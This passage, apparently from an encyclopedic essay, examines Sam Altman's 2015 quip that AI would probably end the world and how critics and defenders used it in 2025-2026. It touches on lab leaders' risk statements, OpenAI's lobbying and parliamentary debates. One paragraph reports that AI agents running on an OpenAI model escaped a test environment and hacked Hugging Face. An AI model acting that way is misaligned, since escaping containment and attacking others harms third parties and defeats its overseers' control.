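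The survey is much better evidence for "many" and "significant" than the remark is. It also shows how unusual the remark was, because if nearly half the respondents gave 10% or more, slightly over half gave less, and even 10% is far below "most likely". But the respondents were researchers, and the people who run AI labs may have had different views.

Those people disagree with one another. Axios reported in February 2024 that Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, while Altman thought AI would probably be great. Views also differed within OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever had become afraid that the technology could wipe out humanity, whereas Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering, said of such predictions, "I just don't know." Google co-founder Larry Page had reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense".

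The Statement on AI Risk is much better evidence about AI labs than anything Altman said on stage. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all deliberately signed the same text while they were building the technology. Their signatures show that they thought extinction was possible enough to deserve the attention governments give to nuclear war, but not that any of them thought it likely or was casual about it. Critics who want to make either claim about the whole industry still have only Altman's joke to quote.

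## How the remark was used and defended in 2025 and 2026

Early one Friday in April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old man from Texas of throwing it, then driving to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to kill everyone inside. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document. That afternoon Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and child. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

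Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, was blunter the following week, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He contrasted people who expect AI to bring abundance with "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity, and thought OpenAI needed to explain the benefits better. Critics replied that OpenAI's own chief executive had been saying alarming things for more than a decade.

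### Gizmodo's two options

Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, a reply to Lehane, quotes the long wording in full and gives readers two options. They can dismiss Altman as unserious and assume that humanity should do nothing, or they can take AI executives at their word that the technology could end the world and ask what to do about it.

Another possibility is that Altman was sincerely worried in 2015 and exaggerated the odds for effect, which would fit his blog posts from that year. He may also have changed his mind since. Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether Altman is serious, and someone who thinks he is a showman can still worry about extinction because Hinton and Bengio do. Gizmodo itself starts from the view that the executives' warnings were as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction.

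Taking Altman at his word also doesn't settle how to respond. The article cites *Terminator 2*, whose heroine sets out to kill the researcher responsible for the machines, can't go through with it, and gets his help to destroy the technology instead. It also asks whether executives who say their product could end life on Earth should go to jail for making terrorist threats. But to make a threat is to say what you intend to do. Altman was predicting something he wanted governments to spend $100 billion preventing, and in June 2015 he had not built anything. The more ordinary response to such a warning is regulation, which he had asked for that March.

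### Who frightened the public

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece on a business news site, quotes the short wording and comments, "If he was joking, it was ill-advised." This accusation is milder than Gizmodo's and harder to rebut, because it doesn't depend on what Altman meant. But the article is about founders who told the public that their own product could replace them or worse, which describes Altman much better in 2023 than in 2015, when he had no AI product. He was already hoping to start a lab in 2015, so he might have guessed that people would keep quoting the line, but he could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT.

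Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column in a technology newsletter, makes a similar case without citing the remark. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) It relies on the February 2015 blog post, the Statement on AI Risk and a 2025 podcast. On the podcast, Altman compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking "what have we done?" Ten years earlier, he had used the same comparison to pitch Musk the idea of a lab. The blog post is better evidence than the remark because anyone can read its whole argument and nobody takes it for a joke.

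Platformer concludes that the people building AI "co-created" the public's disdain for it. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. The column cites one survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly and superintelligence would be mostly harmful, and another in which most Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. People can worry about their jobs without hearing an executive talk about extinction. There is also no sign that the man accused of the attack had the remark in mind. Still, the remark fits awkwardly with Lehane's division, because someone who says AI will most likely end the world sounds like a doomer.

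Platformer's stronger complaint is about OpenAI's lobbying. After the attack, Altman wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. But OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill, and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union. It had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. In May 2025, Altman told senators that ill-considered rules should not hold back American AI (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*). Even in 2015 he wanted regulation to slow innovation only slightly, but he also wanted a new agency to inspect what companies were building. Anyone arguing that he takes the danger too lightly would find better evidence in OpenAI's lobbying than in the remark.

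### Whether Altman favours extinction

Émile Torres made a much more serious accusation in *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (Truthdig, 2026), calling Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who thinks humanity should die out and be replaced by some kind of posthuman. Torres does not use the remark, relying mainly on "The Merge", a 2017 blog post in which Altman guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with the machines. Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario".

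Torres argues that humans and superintelligence would be two species competing for dominance, so they can avoid conflict only by merging. A superintelligence cannot become biological, so humans would have to become digital. Digital people would no longer be *Homo sapiens*, so in Torres's view even Altman's best case is extinction.

"The Merge" supports the part about conflict, but not the claim that merging means becoming digital. Altman wrote that a merge could take many forms, including electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Torres replies that friendship doesn't sound like a true merge. That may be a fair criticism of Altman's choice of word, but it doesn't show that he meant something more radical. Torres has better evidence. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and two years later he signed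 up with the startup Nectome to have it digitised when he dies. But he called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, which implies that there are less extreme ones.

The last step depends on whether a person survives uploading, which philosophers dispute. Altman presumably thinks he might survive, or he would have had little reason to sign up. If he is wrong, uploading everyone would be a catastrophe, but mistaking it for survival is different from wanting people to die. Torres also says Altman believes that people who refuse to merge will end up as slaves. But Altman was talking about what happens if nobody merges when he told The New Yorker that in any version without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

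"The Merge" suggests that Altman would accept, and perhaps welcome, a future in which humans are very different from today. Most people have not agreed to that and could reasonably object. But this attitude differs from the one in the remark, where the "but" before the mention of great companies implies that the end of the world would be bad.

### The defence

In Tom's Guide, Caswell argues that the remark "wasn't a forecast". She thinks Altman was acknowledging that powerful technologies bring great benefits and serious responsibility, and that people miss this because the quotation is usually shared without its "crucial second half" about companies.

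A sentence about what AI "will probably" do is a forecast, even if a loose one, and Altman does not mention responsibility in the half about companies. Caswell adds that serious technologists acknowledge worst-case outcomes and work to prevent them, but Altman called the end of the world the most likely outcome, not the worst case. She does not mention the $100 billion proposal, which would have been much better evidence that he felt some responsibility.

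Caswell may be right about how people share the remark on social media, though nobody seems to have counted. She is wrong if she means the articles that criticise Altman, since Shin, Gizmodo and Capital Brief all quote both halves. It is also unclear whether quoting the second half helps him. The first half alone sounds like a grave warning, and the second half, about great companies, makes him sound callous. Including it helps only against the claim that he was soberly predicting doom, because the full remark is easier to recognise as a joke.

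She also compares fear of AI with earlier alarm about the internet, television and calculators, some of it exaggerated and some of it partly right. That history is a reason to be wary of panics in general, but the fears she lists were about things people can survive, such as shorter attention spans and misinformation. Nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of extinction, so a record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems.

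L'Internaute's *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026), an article on a French news site, calls the remark both a warning about AI and a hope that AI would create great companies. The article defends Altman better than Caswell does, because it mentions that he also recommended spending money on AI safety and had invested in a company working on it. It concludes that the truth is more nuanced than the picture of a dangerous millionaire who would destroy the world to create wealth.

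However, L'Internaute wrongly says that Altman had just created OpenAI, which he and his co-founders did not announce until December 2015. The mistake makes an investor's comment on an industry look like a founder's comment on his own company, so the remark sounds more like both a confession and advertising. The article also suggests that his safety investment foreshadowed ChatGPT, although the company he invested in is unknown.

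The French headline also changes the remark, ending "mais nous aurons eu de grandes entreprises" ("but we will have had great companies"). Altman said only that the companies would come first. In the French version, he looks back after the end of the world and takes comfort in the companies, which is close to the attitude the article says he did not have.

TechRadar gets the date and setting right, but describes Altman as joking about the "vast breadth of outcomes" that AI might bring, when the only outcome he gave for the world was its end. It also notes that part of his prediction has come true, since companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have risen sharply in value. This is weak evidence for the other part, because investors who thought AI was safe also expected it to produce great companies.

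### What Altman said in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Altman mostly presented safety as a condition for getting the benefits of AI. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that May, he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive during President Trump's time in office and said its full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe". In October, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose. He had similarly thought in 2015 that a machine was more likely to kill people through indifference than malice.

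He had to be more explicit in September 2026. That summer, AI agents running on an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Two days after news of the resignation broke, Altman gave Fortune's editor an hour-long interview. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports him saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would stand up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. Her magazine article, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026), adds that he called a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not.

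Someone who still believed the remark would not necessarily have to stop, because the remark has no date. If AI had a 60% chance of ending the world over fifty years, and the risk were the same every year, the chance over the first four years would be only about 7%, which would satisfy the 10% test. Believing the remark is much harder to reconcile with "no gamble", so Altman has probably stopped thinking that the end of the world is likely, if he ever did.

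Altman cannot mean "no gamble" quite literally either, because he also told Shontell that AI had reached a point of "great potential and real risk". Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Altman accepted that AI could escape human control, and argues that at some point a warning has to change what a company does. OpenAI has made some changes. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), it has paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. It also put off selling shares to the public until 2027, and Altman gave the safety concerns as a reason. These decisions are better evidence of how he treats risk than anything he said on stage in 2015, though pausing is much easier than stopping for good.

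Headlines made two of Altman's other comments that autumn sound closer to the remark than they were. On 15 September he said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that "the world is right to be afraid". Constantin (2026) explains in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* that he was talking about a few AI companies gaining too much power, though he also named "a loss of control accident" as one of two big challenges. He added that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do, which is a higher standard than the one he used to justify starting a lab in 2015.

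In October he told a Politico podcast that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, accused him of being ready to "throw humanity under the bus". Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, described his position more soberly. The bad things Altman listed were hacks, scams and misuse. Accepting those is consistent with refusing a 10% risk of extinction, because people can recover from harms like scams.

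The two kinds of harm are harder to separate in practice. The Hugging Face incident was both a hack and a failure to control an AI. Altman told Shontell that such incidents were "all bad" and should not happen. But a company that gets used to hacks by its own models may also get used to early signs of the catastrophe it has promised not to risk.

Altman has come closest to repeating the remark in two interviews with the reporter Mike Allen around a G20 meeting in North Carolina. According to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*, he said in the first that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and in the second that this was the best time in the world to start a company. He still pairs danger with business opportunity, but he now describes the danger more vaguely and no longer puts both in one sentence.

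### In court and in Parliament

Altman does not seem to have publicly explained, retracted or otherwise commented on the remark since he made it, even in April 2026, when critics were quoting it back at him.

The remark does not appear to have come up when Musk's lawsuit went to trial that spring either. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, using testimony from former OpenAI figures and older criticism of his business career. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. The remark would also have been awkward for Musk to use. His lawyers had alleged that Altman only pretended to be altruistic, and a gloomy quip from before OpenAI existed suggests, if anything, that his fear of AI was real.

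British politicians have also debated AI without quoting the remark. On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, debated how to keep advanced AI under control. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, several members cited the Statement on AI Risk, and Lord Goldsmith named Altman as one of its signatories. Three weeks later the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. Nobody quoted the remark in either debate, although ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, had helped some of the speakers. No campaign is known to have used it much either, perhaps because opponents can dismiss it as a joke.

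In the second debate, though, Lord Strasburger quoted Hinton's joke about the end of the world, "It's a good time to be 76", as a serious warning (Hansard, 2026). None of the other speakers called it flippant. Hinton was by then warning people about AI full-time, and his joke, unlike Altman's remark, doesn't mention great companies.
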